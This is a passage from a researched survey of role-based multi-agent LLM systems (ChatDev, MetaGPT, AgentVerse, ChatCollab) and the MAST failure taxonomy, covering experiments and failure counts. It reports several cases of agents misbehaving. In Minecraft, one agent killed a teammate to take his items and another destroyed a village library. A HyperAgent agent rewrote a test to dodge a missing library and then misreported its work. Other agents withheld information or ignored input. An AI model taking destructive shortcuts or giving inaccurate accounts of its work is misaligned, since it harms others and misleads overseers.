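Since the first paper, the team has moved away from the fixed company. Lin and colleagues had the model choose the phases for each project, because the original order could not adapt to different requests. MacNet, from June 2024, replaced the chain with networks that could connect more than a thousand agents. In May 2025 the team introduced a "puppeteer", a central controller that decides which agent should act next as the work goes on. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, accepted the puppeteer paper in September 2025.

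OpenBMB released ChatDev 2.0, also called DevAll, on January 7, 2026. It is a general platform on which users can set up their own agents and workflows without writing code, for tasks such as making charts, 3D models and research reports. OpenBMB now maintains the original software company on a separate branch of the code. A version of the company is also available as a ready-made workflow on the new platform, listed under game development with a tank battle game as a suggested request.

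## MetaGPT: roles defined by documents and procedures

MetaGPT's agents coordinate by handing over documents, while ChatDev's work things out in conversation. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a software company in which each agent receives a specified document and has to produce another. The system comes from the Chinese company DeepWisdom and several universities, and the paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

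### Five jobs and their paperwork

A standard operating procedure is a company's written routine for a kind of work, specifying who does what, in which order, and what each result should look like. Hong and colleagues built such a routine into the agents' prompts and the order in which the harness calls them.

| Role | Main input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The user's request | Product requirements document |
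| Architect | Requirements document | System design, with a file list, interface definitions and a diagram of the calls between parts |
| Project manager | System design | Task list |
| Engineer | Tasks, requirements and design | Code files |
| Quality engineer | Code | Unit tests, which check small pieces of the program |

Each role prompt also contains a name, a goal and constraints. Roles have different tools. For example, the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code.

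The agents publish their documents to a shared message pool instead of sending them to one another, so the engineer can look up the requirements without asking the product manager. Any agent can read the whole pool, but most of it would be a distraction, so each role subscribes to the kinds of message its job needs. An agent starts work only when it has received all the documents it depends on. The architect, for example, waits for the requirements document and needs little from the quality engineer.

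### One request through the company

The parts of the paper's worked example don't quite match. The user asks for a drawing program, but the requirements document and the system design are for a colour meter, a tool that shows the numerical value of the colour under the mouse. The colour meter documents still show how the chain works.

The product manager writes the product requirements document. It restates the request and sets goals, such as updating the values in real time. It also contains user stories ("I want to select any color on the screen"), a pool of requirements and a comparison with five existing tools.

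That document prompts the architect to write the system design. The design uses Tkinter, a standard Python library, for the window and another library to read the screen. It lists four files: `main.py`, `color_picker.py`, `gui.py` and `tests.py`. The template's last heading is for anything unclear, and the architect wrote there that the requirement was clear.

The project manager then makes a task list, with one task per code file, and the engineer writes the files. (The `color_picker.py` in the paper opens an ordinary colour menu and never reads the screen, so it probably belongs to the drawing program.) Before passing the code on, the engineer writes and runs its own tests and tries up to three times to repair the code.

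Finally, the quality engineer writes a test file. In the paper's version, the tests would fail immediately because the line that imports the engineer's class is only a comment. Next to it, the quality engineer suggests moving the class into a file called `color_picker.py`, where the engineer had already put it. The quality engineer either never received the file name or overlooked it, so a fixed handover does not guarantee that the next agent will use earlier agents' work.

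### What a template prevents

Role flipping in CAMEL's sense has little chance to start in MetaGPT. An assistant in CAMEL can start giving orders in any message, but MetaGPT's architect has to fill in headings such as "File list", none of which calls for finished code, and it has no partner waiting for instructions. Hong and colleagues designed MetaGPT with CAMEL's repeated instructions and endless loops in mind. They also wanted to prevent idle chatter, and in their invented example, a product manager says hello to an architect, who replies by asking about lunch.

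However, a template restricts the form of an answer more than its content. An architect could still put whole functions under "Implementation approach". In the colour meter's design, the architect chose the testing library and named the test file, decisions a quality engineer might have expected to make. The jobs also overlap by design, since both engineers write tests and fix bugs. Later researchers have measured how often MetaGPT's agents overstep their roles despite the templates.

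A copy of the model given the architect's input and template, but no job title, would probably still produce a file list. If so, the division of labour comes mostly from the workflow rather than the agents. The workflow determines what each copy reads and the format of its answer, and in the paper's main version the agents carry nothing over from one project to the next.

An appendix to the MetaGPT paper describes an early mechanism for agents to revise their own prompts. Before each project, every agent reviews the feedback from earlier projects and revises the constraints in its prompt, and the harness stores the summaries for later projects. Over time, the architect's and engineer's prompts could develop lasting differences that no person wrote.

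### Adding roles to a lone engineer

To test whether the roles help, Hong and colleagues started with an engineer working alone and added other roles. Human raters scored executability from 1 (the program fails) to 4 (flawless). The researchers also counted how many corrections a person had to make to the code, each typically up to three lines.

| Roles | Lines of code | Cost | Human corrections | Executability |
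|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 83 | $0.915 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer and product manager | 112 | $1.059 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, product manager and architect | 143 | $1.204 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Engineer, product manager and project manager | 205 | $1.251 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| All four | 191 | $1.385 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

With all four roles, the programs went from complete failure to flawless, needed a quarter of the corrections and cost about 51% more. But these are averages over only two tasks, so a one-point improvement in one program raises the average by 0.5, which is the whole gain from adding the architect to the engineer and product manager. Adding the project manager made no difference to executability without the architect, but raised it by 1.5 points with the architect. That makes sense if a task list needs a design, but two programs are too few to rule out luck. The experiment did not include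 the quality engineer.

The researchers compared MetaGPT with ChatDev on seven tasks from their own set of 70, including a Snake game and a customer database. MetaGPT averaged 3.9 for executability and ChatDev 2.1. ChatDev tied on one task, a program for handling Excel files, and scored lower on the rest. MetaGPT was also faster (541 seconds against 762) and needed fewer human corrections (0.83 per project against 2.5), but it used about 60% more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

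This result may be unreliable. Hong and colleagues don't say who the raters were, how many there were, or whether they knew which system had written each program. Another table in the paper gives the averages as 3.75 and 2.25, which no seven whole-number scores can produce. The seven tasks may also have suited MetaGPT, since a version that didn't run its code scored 3.67 on them but 3.36 across all 70 tasks.

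MetaGPT's score also depends on the model. On five tasks, it scored 3.8 with GPT-4 and 2.8 with GPT-3.5. Hong and colleagues don't say which model ChatDev used. If it was GPT-3.5, as in ChatDev's own experiments, the model could explain much of the gap between the two systems. In the ChatDev paper, Qian and colleagues found that ChatDev scored well above MetaGPT. Each team's system won on the tasks and measures that the team had chosen.

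### Roles, documents or extra computation

A more basic problem with the role experiment is that each new role also brought a new planning document and at least one more call to the model. The lone engineer had no requirements document or design and used less computation, so any of these differences could explain its poor score.

A better baseline would be one agent without a job title that wrote the same requirements document, design and task list before coding, with the same tools and about the same number of tokens. If that agent did as well as the company, the benefit would come from the documents. A second baseline could let a lone engineer use the extra tokens to revise its code, without planning documents. Nobody appears to have run either baseline on MetaGPT.

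The MetaGPT paper allows a rough comparison between MetaGPT and a single call to GPT-4. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests, MetaGPT with GPT-4 solved 85.9%. The researchers compared this with the 67% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 alone. But when they ran GPT-4 themselves and used a short script to extract the code from its answers, it solved 81.2%. They also report that letting the engineer run its code added 4.2 points to MetaGPT's score, so MetaGPT solved about 81.7% without this feature. The roles and documents together therefore added about half a point over a single call on these problems. However, HumanEval is a poor test of planning because each problem requires only one function.

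*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* has a larger comparison on small problems. With GPT-4o, Gao and colleagues found that a single agent solved 152 of the 164 HumanEval problems and MetaGPT solved 130. On DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data science problems, the single agent solved 504 and MetaGPT solved 170. Many DS-1000 answers are only a line or two of code, so a simulated company that writes a requirements document is poorly suited to producing them. Because the single agent also didn't write MetaGPT's documents, the result shows that the whole procedure can worsen performance on small tasks, but not which part is responsible.

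Other researchers have come closer to the missing baseline with other systems. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* tested workflows designed automatically by a program called AFlow. A single conversation that took on each agent's prompt in turn solved 91.1% of HumanEval, compared with 90.1% for separate agents. On a set of questions that require facts from several documents, it scored 68.4, compared with 72.1 for the separate agents. The single agent kept all the role prompts, so the experiment tests whether the agents need to be separate, not whether they need roles.

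*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) replaced teams of three or four agents with a single call to GPT-4o-mini. Where a team had a decomposer, a solver and a verifier, the single agent went through the same stages itself, writing sections headed "decompose", "solve" and "verify". Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school mathematics and rose from 84% to 88% on questions that need several facts, while token use fell by more than half. Both versions scored 100% on HumanEval, but Li checked only whether the code was valid Python, not whether it worked.

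*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* by Prajapati and Mohite (2026) includes a version of the other missing baseline, extra computation without roles. They ran a refiner, planner, worker, checker and judge on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On 500 school mathematics problems, the five roles solved 82.0%. One agent that checked its own answer in a second call solved 86.2%, with less than a seventh of the tokens. Extra checking can also break correct answers. On HumanEval, a second call that told the model to write out the function again fixed four answers and broke 51. With a gentler instruction, it fixed two and broke none.

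The same experiment shows a risk in strict templates. When the five agents had to exchange messages in JSON, a rigid data format, they solved only 45.0% of a 200-problem sample. Prajapati and Mohite attribute this to the model's malformed JSON, which confused each later agent in turn. The roles were the same in both versions, so the 37-point difference came from the format of the handovers. MetaGPT's templates are looser than JSON, and a current frontier model would have much less trouble with either, but a company that relies on documents to keep its agents in role needs a model that can fill them in.

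Planning documents should be most useful for larger programs, but the evidence on those is limited. Gao and colleagues also tested 30 small software projects. A single agent completed 24 of them and MetaGPT completed 11, but the single agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the MetaGPT programs came from existing traces in the MAST collection, so the models were different. *An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (2026) reports that a larger share of classes (units of code) compiled when one arrangement of role-based agents wrote them than when a lone model did. But the share was low for every method, and the generated code amounted to between 1% and 25% of the real application.

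The structure of the task may matter more than the roles. *AgentRadio* (2026) describes experiments by Kim and colleagues on 260 configurations of agents and models. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial research, which splits into parts that agents can do at the same time. On planning how to craft items in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every team did between 39.1% and 70.0% worse than a single agent. A software project involves some of both kinds of work, since several engineers can write files at once, but only after the architect has decided how the files fit together.

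### From MetaGPT to Atoms

DeepWisdom has since turned the framework into a commercial product. In an April 2025 press release, MetaGPT (2025) announced MetaGPT X, or MGX, with a product manager, an architect, an engineer and a data analyst that still follow standard operating procedures. The product's Product Hunt listing, *MGX (now Atoms)*, also mentions a team leader and invites users to chat with the agents. VentureBeat's *MetaGPT's coordinated AI teams promise to accelerate software development* describes predefined responsibilities and a structured pipeline, much like those in the original paper.

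In January 2026 the company released Atoms, which its website describes as a "Vibe Business Team" built on MetaGPT and MGX. According to KrASIA's *From MetaGPT to Atoms*, DeepWisdom's founder believes AI coding tools should behave like companies, not individual engineers. The Chinese blog lmlearning.cn lists a team leader, researcher, product manager, architect, engineer and search engine optimization specialist. The original project manager and quality engineer are missing from this list, and the team leader seems to have taken over coordination.

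The company roles therefore remain, and more of them are now devoted to selling the product. It is harder to tell from these descriptions whether the agents still exchange fixed documents. The blog also describes a "Race Mode", in which several teams attempt the same task, possibly on different models such as Claude, Gemini and Qwen, and the user picks the best result.

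## AgentVerse: roles chosen by the model for each task

In AgentVerse, a copy of the model chooses the team's jobs after reading the task, and it can choose again if the first team does poorly. The designers of ChatDev and MetaGPT instead fixed the jobs in advance. Chen, Su and colleagues presented *AgentVerse* at ICLR in 2024. Most of them worked at Tsinghua University, and several also worked on ChatDev. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes static role allocation, where designers set the roles before work begins, from dynamic role allocation, where the roles depend on the task. AgentVerse is an early example of dynamic allocation.

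### Hiring a team for a calculator

AgentVerse works in rounds of four stages: recruitment, decision, action and evaluation. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a calculator with a window and buttons, and all the agents run on GPT-4.

One copy of the model, the recruiter Mᵣ, takes the goal g and generates a list of expert descriptions. The harness gives each description to a new copy, and these copies form the team M = Mᵣ(g). For the calculator, the recruiter listed an experienced programmer, a software developer, an interface designer and a software tester. It generated the titles, but the researchers fixed the number of experts for each kind of task.

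The team agrees on a program, the harness runs it, and an evaluator scores the result. The recruiter then receives the evaluator's comments and can keep or change the team. When the task was to write a calculator, the team's first version had no keyboard commands for deleting, clearing or calculating. The evaluator gave the team's second version a 9 on all four measures, while a single agent's second version scored 9, 9, 8 and 8.

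Chen and colleagues credit the designer with a friendlier interface and the tester with more robust code. The group's program handles more kinds of error, but it passes the user's expression to Python's `eval`, which runs any code it receives. The single agent's program limits what `eval` can run. One program from each side is weak evidence about which arrangement is better.

In another example, the task was to give advice on a hydrogen storage station in Ohio. The recruiter first chose a chemical engineer, a civil engineer and an environmental scientist. The evaluator's feedback recommended more attention to costs and suggested experts in advanced materials and fuel cells. The recruiter then chose a chemical engineer, an economist and a lawyer. The first version of the paper, *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023), includes five recruiter prompts for other tasks, and all five give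 an electrical engineer, an economist and a lawyer as the sample answer. If the Ohio prompt used the same sample, the recruiter may have copied the economist and the lawyer from it.

### Equals, or one solver and several reviewers

Recruited experts can discuss a task in two ways. In the horizontal form, the agents are equals who each give their own decision aᵢ, and a function f, such as summarization, combines these decisions into the group's decision A = f({aᵢ}). AgentVerse uses this form for consulting and for tasks with tools, where the agents need to divide up the work.

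In the vertical form, one agent is the solver and the others are reviewers. The solver proposes an initial decision a₀, the reviewers criticize it, and the solver revises it until they agree or reach a limit. The decision after k revisions is A = aₖ. AgentVerse uses this form for mathematics and code, which need a single answer.

The recruited roles have little detail. In the coding prompts, the solver has no job title. Each reviewer has a one-line description, and all reviewers get the same instruction to check the code and write out a correct version. A reviewer that rewrites the code is therefore keeping to its role. Because no prompt lists responsibilities that belong to only one expert, overstepping is hard to define.

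When agents work as equals, they divide responsibilities through discussion. In one task, two agents had to explain a number game, write code to solve it and find similar games. One agreed to explain the rules and find similar games, but only explained the rules. The evaluator noticed the omission, and an agent looked for similar games in the next round. The neglected duty came from the agents' agreement rather than from a role title.

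Role labels with so little detail may not help much. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) compared several kinds of role prompt on data science tasks, using GPT-4o-mini. Professional labels did no better than no role. Instructions that included an expert's procedure raised F1, a measure of classification accuracy, above 94 on two datasets where labels alone reached about 42 and 65.

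### A lone agent against a group

Chen and colleagues compared three arrangements, using the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The plain agent reasons step by step and answers. The solo version uses all of AgentVerse's stages but has only one agent making decisions, while the group version has several. The conversation score is how often GPT-4 preferred the agents' replies to human ones. The writing score is the share of required concepts included in the text, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

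| Task | GPT-3.5 plain | GPT-3.5 solo | GPT-3.5 group | GPT-4 plain | GPT-4 solo | GPT-4 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81.6 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Creative writing | 76.6 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| School mathematics | 80.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| Logic puzzles | – | – | – | 59.5 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

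The gains from adding agents are mostly small. On HumanEval, the GPT-4 group solved three more of the 164 problems than the solo agent. On mathematics, the groups did worse than the solo agent with both models. In a separate test of group size, with three runs per setting, the average score across mathematics and code was 78.3 for one agent and 78.7 for three. The solo average varied between runs by more than this 0.4-point difference.

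None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the recruited roles. The solo version also has a recruiter, so the difference between solo and group comes from the discussion. The solo version differs from the plain one in evaluation and repeated attempts as well as recruitment. On HumanEval with GPT-4, an extra agent also wrote tests for the code, which may explain much of the solo version's gain.

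The largest difference came from ten tasks that required several tools, such as a search engine and a program for running code. The group completed nine of them, and a lone agent completed three. However, the lone agent used a standard design called ReAct, without AgentVerse's evaluator. In six of its seven failures, it stopped before it had met all the requirements, a mistake that an evaluator is meant to catch. The researchers graded the answers themselves and were generous at least once, when they credited the group with comparing car prices although it had not found the price of the Tesla.

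Groups of agents also use more computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same budget of reasoning tokens and found that single agents did better on questions that require several linked facts. One of the multi-agent designs gave each worker its own role.

### Giving up a correct answer

In the GPT-3.5 groups, an agent that began with the right answer sometimes dropped it after another agent's mistaken criticism. Chen and colleagues trace about 10% of the errors in mathematics to this. The group got 48 of the 250 test problems wrong, so about five errors came about this way. The group solved four fewer problems than the solo agent, so these errors could account for the whole gap. The researchers limited the mathematics teams to two agents because additional reviewers made mistaken criticism more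 likely.

A solver that gives way to a confident but mistaken reviewer has the opposite problem from one that ignores input, and it isn't necessarily violating its role. Its prompt instructs it to use the reviewers' opinions to produce the correct solution, so it is doing roughly what it was assigned to do. The fault lies partly in the prompt, which doesn't specify when the solver should keep its own answer.

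Chen and colleagues did not see the problem in GPT-4 groups, but later models have it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined 82 cases in which models, including GPT-5.4, answered correctly alone but wrongly after reading another agent's message. In 77 of them, the model gave the other agent's wrong answer rather than a different wrong one.

Discussion can also correct errors, but it often introduces as many as it corrects. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) studied 487 cases in which an agent adopted a colleague's answer only after seeing the full reasoning behind it. In about 34% of them the agent went from right to wrong, in 30% from wrong to right, and in the rest from one wrong answer to another. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that colleagues did more harm when they agreed on a wrong answer than good when they agreed on the right one. Part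 of that difference may arise because the questions a model first gets wrong tend to be harder.

### Three behaviours in Minecraft

Chen and colleagues also had agents make paper, paintings and bookshelves in Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building things. They skipped recruitment and described every agent as "an experienced Minecraft player". The agents planned together as equals. Another agent then extracted each one's task from the discussion, and Voyager, an existing Minecraft agent running on GPT-4, carried it out. All the players had the same role, so their roles can't explain differences in their behaviour. The paper names three kinds of behaviour and illustrates them with dialogues, but doesn't report how often each occurred.

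The first is volunteering. Alice proposed that one player gather sugar cane while the other waited to make the paper, and Bob suggested that both gather it instead. In another run, Alice offered her sugar cane to Bob, who had the crafting table. In a third, Alice and Bob finished their own tasks and offered to help Charlie find leather. The players shared a goal and could see who was behind, which explains this well enough. The instructions may also have encouraged it, since AgentVerse's prompt for discussions about tools asks for a "highly efficient" division of work and the Minecraft prompt may have been similar.

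In the example of conformity, Charlie was supposed to gather leather but made unrelated items. Alice and Bob pointed this out, and Charlie admitted to being sidetracked and returned to the task. The criticism was correct in this case, but in the mathematics tests the same readiness to accept criticism led the group to wrong answers.

Some agents also acted destructively. Bob agreed to drop some wool and sticks for Alice to pick up, but Alice killed him and collected what he dropped. In another run, Bob was supposed to craft books but broke up a village library to get them instead. Chen and colleagues describe such acts as occasional shortcuts to greater efficiency.

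The call that made the agreement and the calls that carried it out had different inputs, so the killing was not necessarily treachery. Voyager received only the extracted task. If that task was to collect wool and sticks, with no mention that Bob would hand them over, killing him was a quick way to get them. The role may have contributed some knowledge, since an experienced player would know that dead players drop their belongings, but it did not call for violence.

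### ChatCollab: fixed titles, free timing

AgentVerse lets the model choose the roles but fixes the order of work, whereas *ChatCollab* (Klieger, Charitsis and colleagues, 2024) fixes the roles and lets the agents decide when to act. It put agents acting as a chief executive, a product manager and a developer in a Slack channel with a human client who wanted a tic-tac-toe game. Each agent regularly checks a shared log of events and decides whether to write a message, produce a file or do nothing.

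The agents mostly kept to their jobs. The developer, for example, waited for the product manager's requirements document before writing code. Klieger and colleagues say this behaviour was not preset, but the developer's role prompt included an instruction to wait for that document, and a shared prompt repeated it. In a run with a tester, the chief executive praised the code before the tester had reported on it. The tester then listed two missing features and asked the developer to add them instead of rewriting the code.

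To measure differences between the roles, the researchers collected 237 messages and had GPT-4 Turbo sort them into the twelve categories of Bales' Interaction Process Analysis, a 1950 method for studying small groups. Its labels matched human labels in 78.1% of the cases checked (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.729). Suggestions made up 19% of the chief executive's messages, 11% of the product manager's and less than 5% of the developer's. The developer mostly gave information and encouragement.

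These differences fit the role prompts, which tell the chief executive to coordinate the others. But there were only about ten messages per run, and the percentages combine runs with different instructions about how to communicate. The agents' titles also didn't stop them from changing their style when given a new instruction. Changing one line of the shared prompt to tell them to ask for opinions increased the number of messages that gave or asked for opinions by 600% over the control runs, though probably from a very small number.

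### Roles that last for one round

The civil engineer on the Ohio project existed for one round. Any advice it left in the plan was available to every later agent, whatever its title, as the code was in ChatDev. AgentVerse can therefore easily create and remove differences in function between agents.

Evidence from inside models also links the difference to the prompt. Some models consist partly of many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. *Dynamic Expert Pruning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that agents with different roles used measurably different sets of experts, and that the prompts alone predicted which ones. Roles may not need separate agents. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) combined several roles into one adjustment to a single agent's activations and got results competitive with multi-agent systems at a twentieth of the cost.

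Without a recruiter, agents may change roles even more freely. In Dochkina's *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), eight agents that chose their own roles for each task produced 5,006 different role names. Her index of role stability was close to zero, although a new name doesn't always mean a new job. In other experiments, the harness kept a skill profile for each agent and assigned work to match, and the index rose from 0.75 with four agents to 0.906 with 64. Dochkina also gives 75% and 91% as the shares of unique roles at those team sizes. The high scores could therefore reflect lasting specialization based on the stored profiles, or the index may measure how varied the roles were instead of how long agents kept them.

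A small change to AgentVerse would provide a better test. After the first round, the harness could keep the civil engineer's conversation, change its title to lawyer, and compare its advice with that of a lawyer who started fresh. If the former engineer kept returning to soil and foundations, the earlier conversation would still be shaping its advice despite the new title. Giving the same conversation to the economist would show whether the habit was specific to that copy or would appear in any copy that read it.

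## MAST: a count of how multi-agent systems fail

The papers on CAMEL and AgentVerse give examples of agents misbehaving, but no counts. Cemri, Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, counted failures in seven multi-agent systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which NeurIPS accepted that year. They sorted the failures into 14 types, or failure modes, and named the list MAST. Role disobedience makes up only 1.5% of the failures they recorded, although that figure is easy to misread.

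### Reading 150 traces

Six experts began by reading 150 traces from five systems: ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent (which repairs bugs in existing software), AppWorld (whose agents operate services such as email and music), and AG2 (which solved mathematics problems). The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. They used grounded theory, a research method that starts without a list of categories. They labelled whatever went wrong, compared the labels, and stopped when further traces added nothing new.

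Three annotators then tested the definitions. In each of three rounds, they separately labelled the same five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the list. By the final rounds, their agreement had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They had spent about ten hours settling disagreements by then, so people working only from the written definitions would probably agree less. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 on two systems that were not used to develop the list.

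Most of the final 1,642 traces have labels only from a judge model, OpenAI's o1. It read each trace with the definitions and some human-labelled examples, and marked each of the 14 modes as present or absent. Its agreement with the human experts was 0.77, or 0.58 without the examples. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs. These scores cover all the modes together, and the team released only 21 traces with labels from three experts each. A rare failure would appear in very few of those traces, so the scores are weak evidence of how well o1 recognizes role disobedience.

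The 14 failure modes fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the work. None of them describes an agent that defends the interests of its role, such as a reviewer that rejects good code to keep its influence. The experts were free to add such a category, so its absence is weak evidence that the behaviour was uncommon. The evidence is weaker still for ChatDev, because each copy of the model lasts for only one conversation.

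### Disobeyed, ignored, withheld or lost

MAST defines role disobedience broadly, as a failure to keep to the "defined responsibilities and constraints of an assigned role", which may lead to an agent "behaving like another". Ignored input includes both disregarding other agents' input or recommendations and "failing to adequately consider" them.

Two other modes can look much like ignored input. In information withholding (FM-2.4), an agent fails to share something important that could affect other agents' decisions. In loss of conversation history (FM-1.4), an agent unexpectedly loses part of its context, so it disregards recent exchanges and returns to an earlier state.

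Suppose the Snake game ships with a bug that lets the snake reverse into its own neck. If the reviewer found the bug but didn't report it, the reviewer withheld information. If the programmer read the reviewer's report but didn't act on it, the programmer ignored input. If the report had dropped out of the programmer's context, the system lost history. The bug is the same in all three cases, but the fix belongs in the reviewer's prompt in the first, the programmer's prompt in the second and the harness's memory in the third.

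The paper gives a clear example of ignored input from a system in which agents review one another's mathematics. In the problem, a painter needs seven hours for each of 12 rooms and has finished five. One agent answered that 14 hours of work remained, then reviewed another agent's correct answer of 49. Its feedback objected to the step 84 − (7 × 5) and proposed the equivalent 84 − 35, but agreed that 49 hours remained. The agent rated its confidence in this feedback at 10 out of 10. It then gave 14 as its final answer again, although it had clearly received the other agent's solution.

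In the example of withholding, an agent that operated a phone service had the required username format but did not give it to its supervisor, whose logins kept failing. The supervisor could also have asked for it. In the example of lost history, a HyperAgent agent found that a library was missing and rewrote the test to avoid it. It later reported that someone still needed to install the library, as if it had never made the change.

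Cemri and colleagues warn that a judge model may confuse modes with similar symptoms. Some pairs of modes tended to appear in the same traces, with correlations up to 0.63. Newer judge models may do better when researchers give them narrower labels. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) uses separate labels for information that an agent never shared, shared late or ignored, and for information that was overruled in a dispute. Two judge models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 luna, agreed on 93% to 97% of these labels over 360 runs. Raw agreement can be high because a label is rare, but humans and judges agreed at similar rates on the 12 runs that humans checked.

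Some of MAST's categories also depend on how a system stores its conversation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that lost history, conversation resets and repeated steps require a shared process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context. Ignored input still arises, and its closest match in the paper's own list is an agent that delegates work and then fails to use the result.

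### The Navigator's unsent repair

In HyperAgent, a Planner sends requests to a Navigator, which finds code, an Editor, which changes it, and an Executor, which runs it. In one run, the agents had to fix a bug that blocked input to on-screen controls in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The Navigator looked up the code for a slider and a button. In its internal response, it also worked out a possible fix and wrote sample code that redrew the chart whenever the slider moved. Its message to the Planner contained the existing code for the controls but not the fix.

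Cemri and colleagues gave this trace two labels: role disobedience, because the Navigator devised a repair, which was not its job, and information withholding, because it did not pass the repair on. These labels conflict, since sending the repair would have taken the Navigator further outside its role, and if it had kept strictly to that role it would have had no repair to withhold. The message the Planner received was just what a Navigator should send. A better role prompt could resolve the conflict by telling the Navigator to report any likely cause or repair but leave the change to the Editor.

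The log also lists the internal response and the message under different names, "Inner-Navigator-Assistant" and "Navigator->Planner". If a separate step in the harness condensed the response into the message, the Navigator may not have decided to withhold anything.

The paper's other examples give similar behavior different labels. In a run on another Matplotlib bug, the Navigator again did not share a solution, but the paper labels the run with role disobedience, repeated steps and conversation reset, not information withholding. In a run on Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the Navigator found the cause of a bug and wrote a repair, but sent the Planner only the location and the existing code. The paper labels this example reasoning–action mismatch (FM-2.6) and does not mention role disobedience. The printed labels may be incomplete, but reasoning–action mismatch is nearly nine times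 as common as role disobedience in the full data, so relabeling even a small share of those cases as role disobedience would change the count of role violations considerably.

### Shares of failures and counts of runs

The first column of figures in the table gives each mode's percentage across all 1,642 traces, from version 3 of the paper. The other columns give the number of runs in which o1 found the failure, out of 100 runs with open models for each pair of company and model, or 400 in total. Qwen is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, from 2024, and CodeLlama is the much smaller CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, from 2023.

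| Failure mode | Share (%) | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeys the task | 11.8 | 35 | 12 | 76 | 94 |
| **Disobeys its role** | **1.5** | **4** | **1** | **45** | **12** |
| Repeats steps | 15.7 | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Loses history | 2.8 | 1 | 0 | 46 | 23 |
| Does not know when to stop | 12.4 | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Restarts the conversation | 2.2 | 2 | 0 | 50 | 9 |
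| Does not ask for clarification | 6.8 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| Strays from the task | 7.4 | 9 | 0 | 76 | 57 |
| Withholds information | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Ignores another agent's input** | **1.9** | **2** | **12** | **42** | **40** |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2 | 20 | 16 | 93 | 18 |
| Ends too early | 6.2 | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| Does not check, or checks only partly | 8.2 | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |
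| Checks incorrectly | 9.1 | 12 | 32 | 69 | 56 |
| Sum | 100.05 | 293 | 213 | 801 | 580 |

The 14 percentages add up to 100, apart from rounding, so the 1.5% for role disobedience is a share of the failures recorded, not of the runs. Shares of runs would have no reason to add up to 100, because a run can have several failures or none. The two shares can differ widely. When ChatDev's agents ran on CodeLlama, they disobeyed their roles in 45 of 100 runs, but role disobedience made up only 5.6% of the 801 failures o1 recorded in those runs.

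Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* allows a rough estimate for the GPT and Claude models. The page covers their 1,242 traces and gives the average share of the 14 failure modes present in each system's runs. Weighted by the number of runs, these averages come to about 2.5 failures per run, or 3,060 in all. The open-model runs add 1,887, for a total of about 4,950. Role disobedience, at 1.5% of this total, would be about 74 cases. The open-model runs account for 62 of them, which leaves about a dozen in the 1,242 GPT and Claude runs, or roughly 1%. Ignored input, at 1.9%, would be about 94 cases. The open-model runs alone have 96, so the GPT and Claude runs would have almost none.

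This estimate could be off. The percentages are rounded, and the Stanford page may contain a mistake, since it gives ChatDev and MetaGPT identical averages with GPT-4o and also gives three other systems identical averages. But when Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, the rates of role disobedience and ignored input were both 0% throughout. The 1.5% figure seems to come mostly from CodeLlama, a small model that is now three years old. Researchers who define role violations differently have found much higher rates in the same two companies.

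The open-model runs come closest in the paper to an experiment that varies both the model and the company. CodeLlama disobeyed its role in 45 ChatDev runs and Qwen in 4; in MetaGPT the counts were 12 and 1. Changing the model changed the count eleven- or twelvefold, while changing the company changed CodeLlama's count about fourfold. Qwen's counts are too small to compare the companies. CodeLlama also lost its history in 46 ChatDev runs. An agent that loses part of its context may also lose track of its role, but the totals don't show whether the same runs had both problems.

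The pattern was different for ignored input, which appeared in 42 ChatDev runs and 40 MetaGPT runs with CodeLlama, but in 2 ChatDev runs and 12 MetaGPT runs with Qwen. MetaGPT's agents receive long documents from several other agents, so they may have more to overlook.

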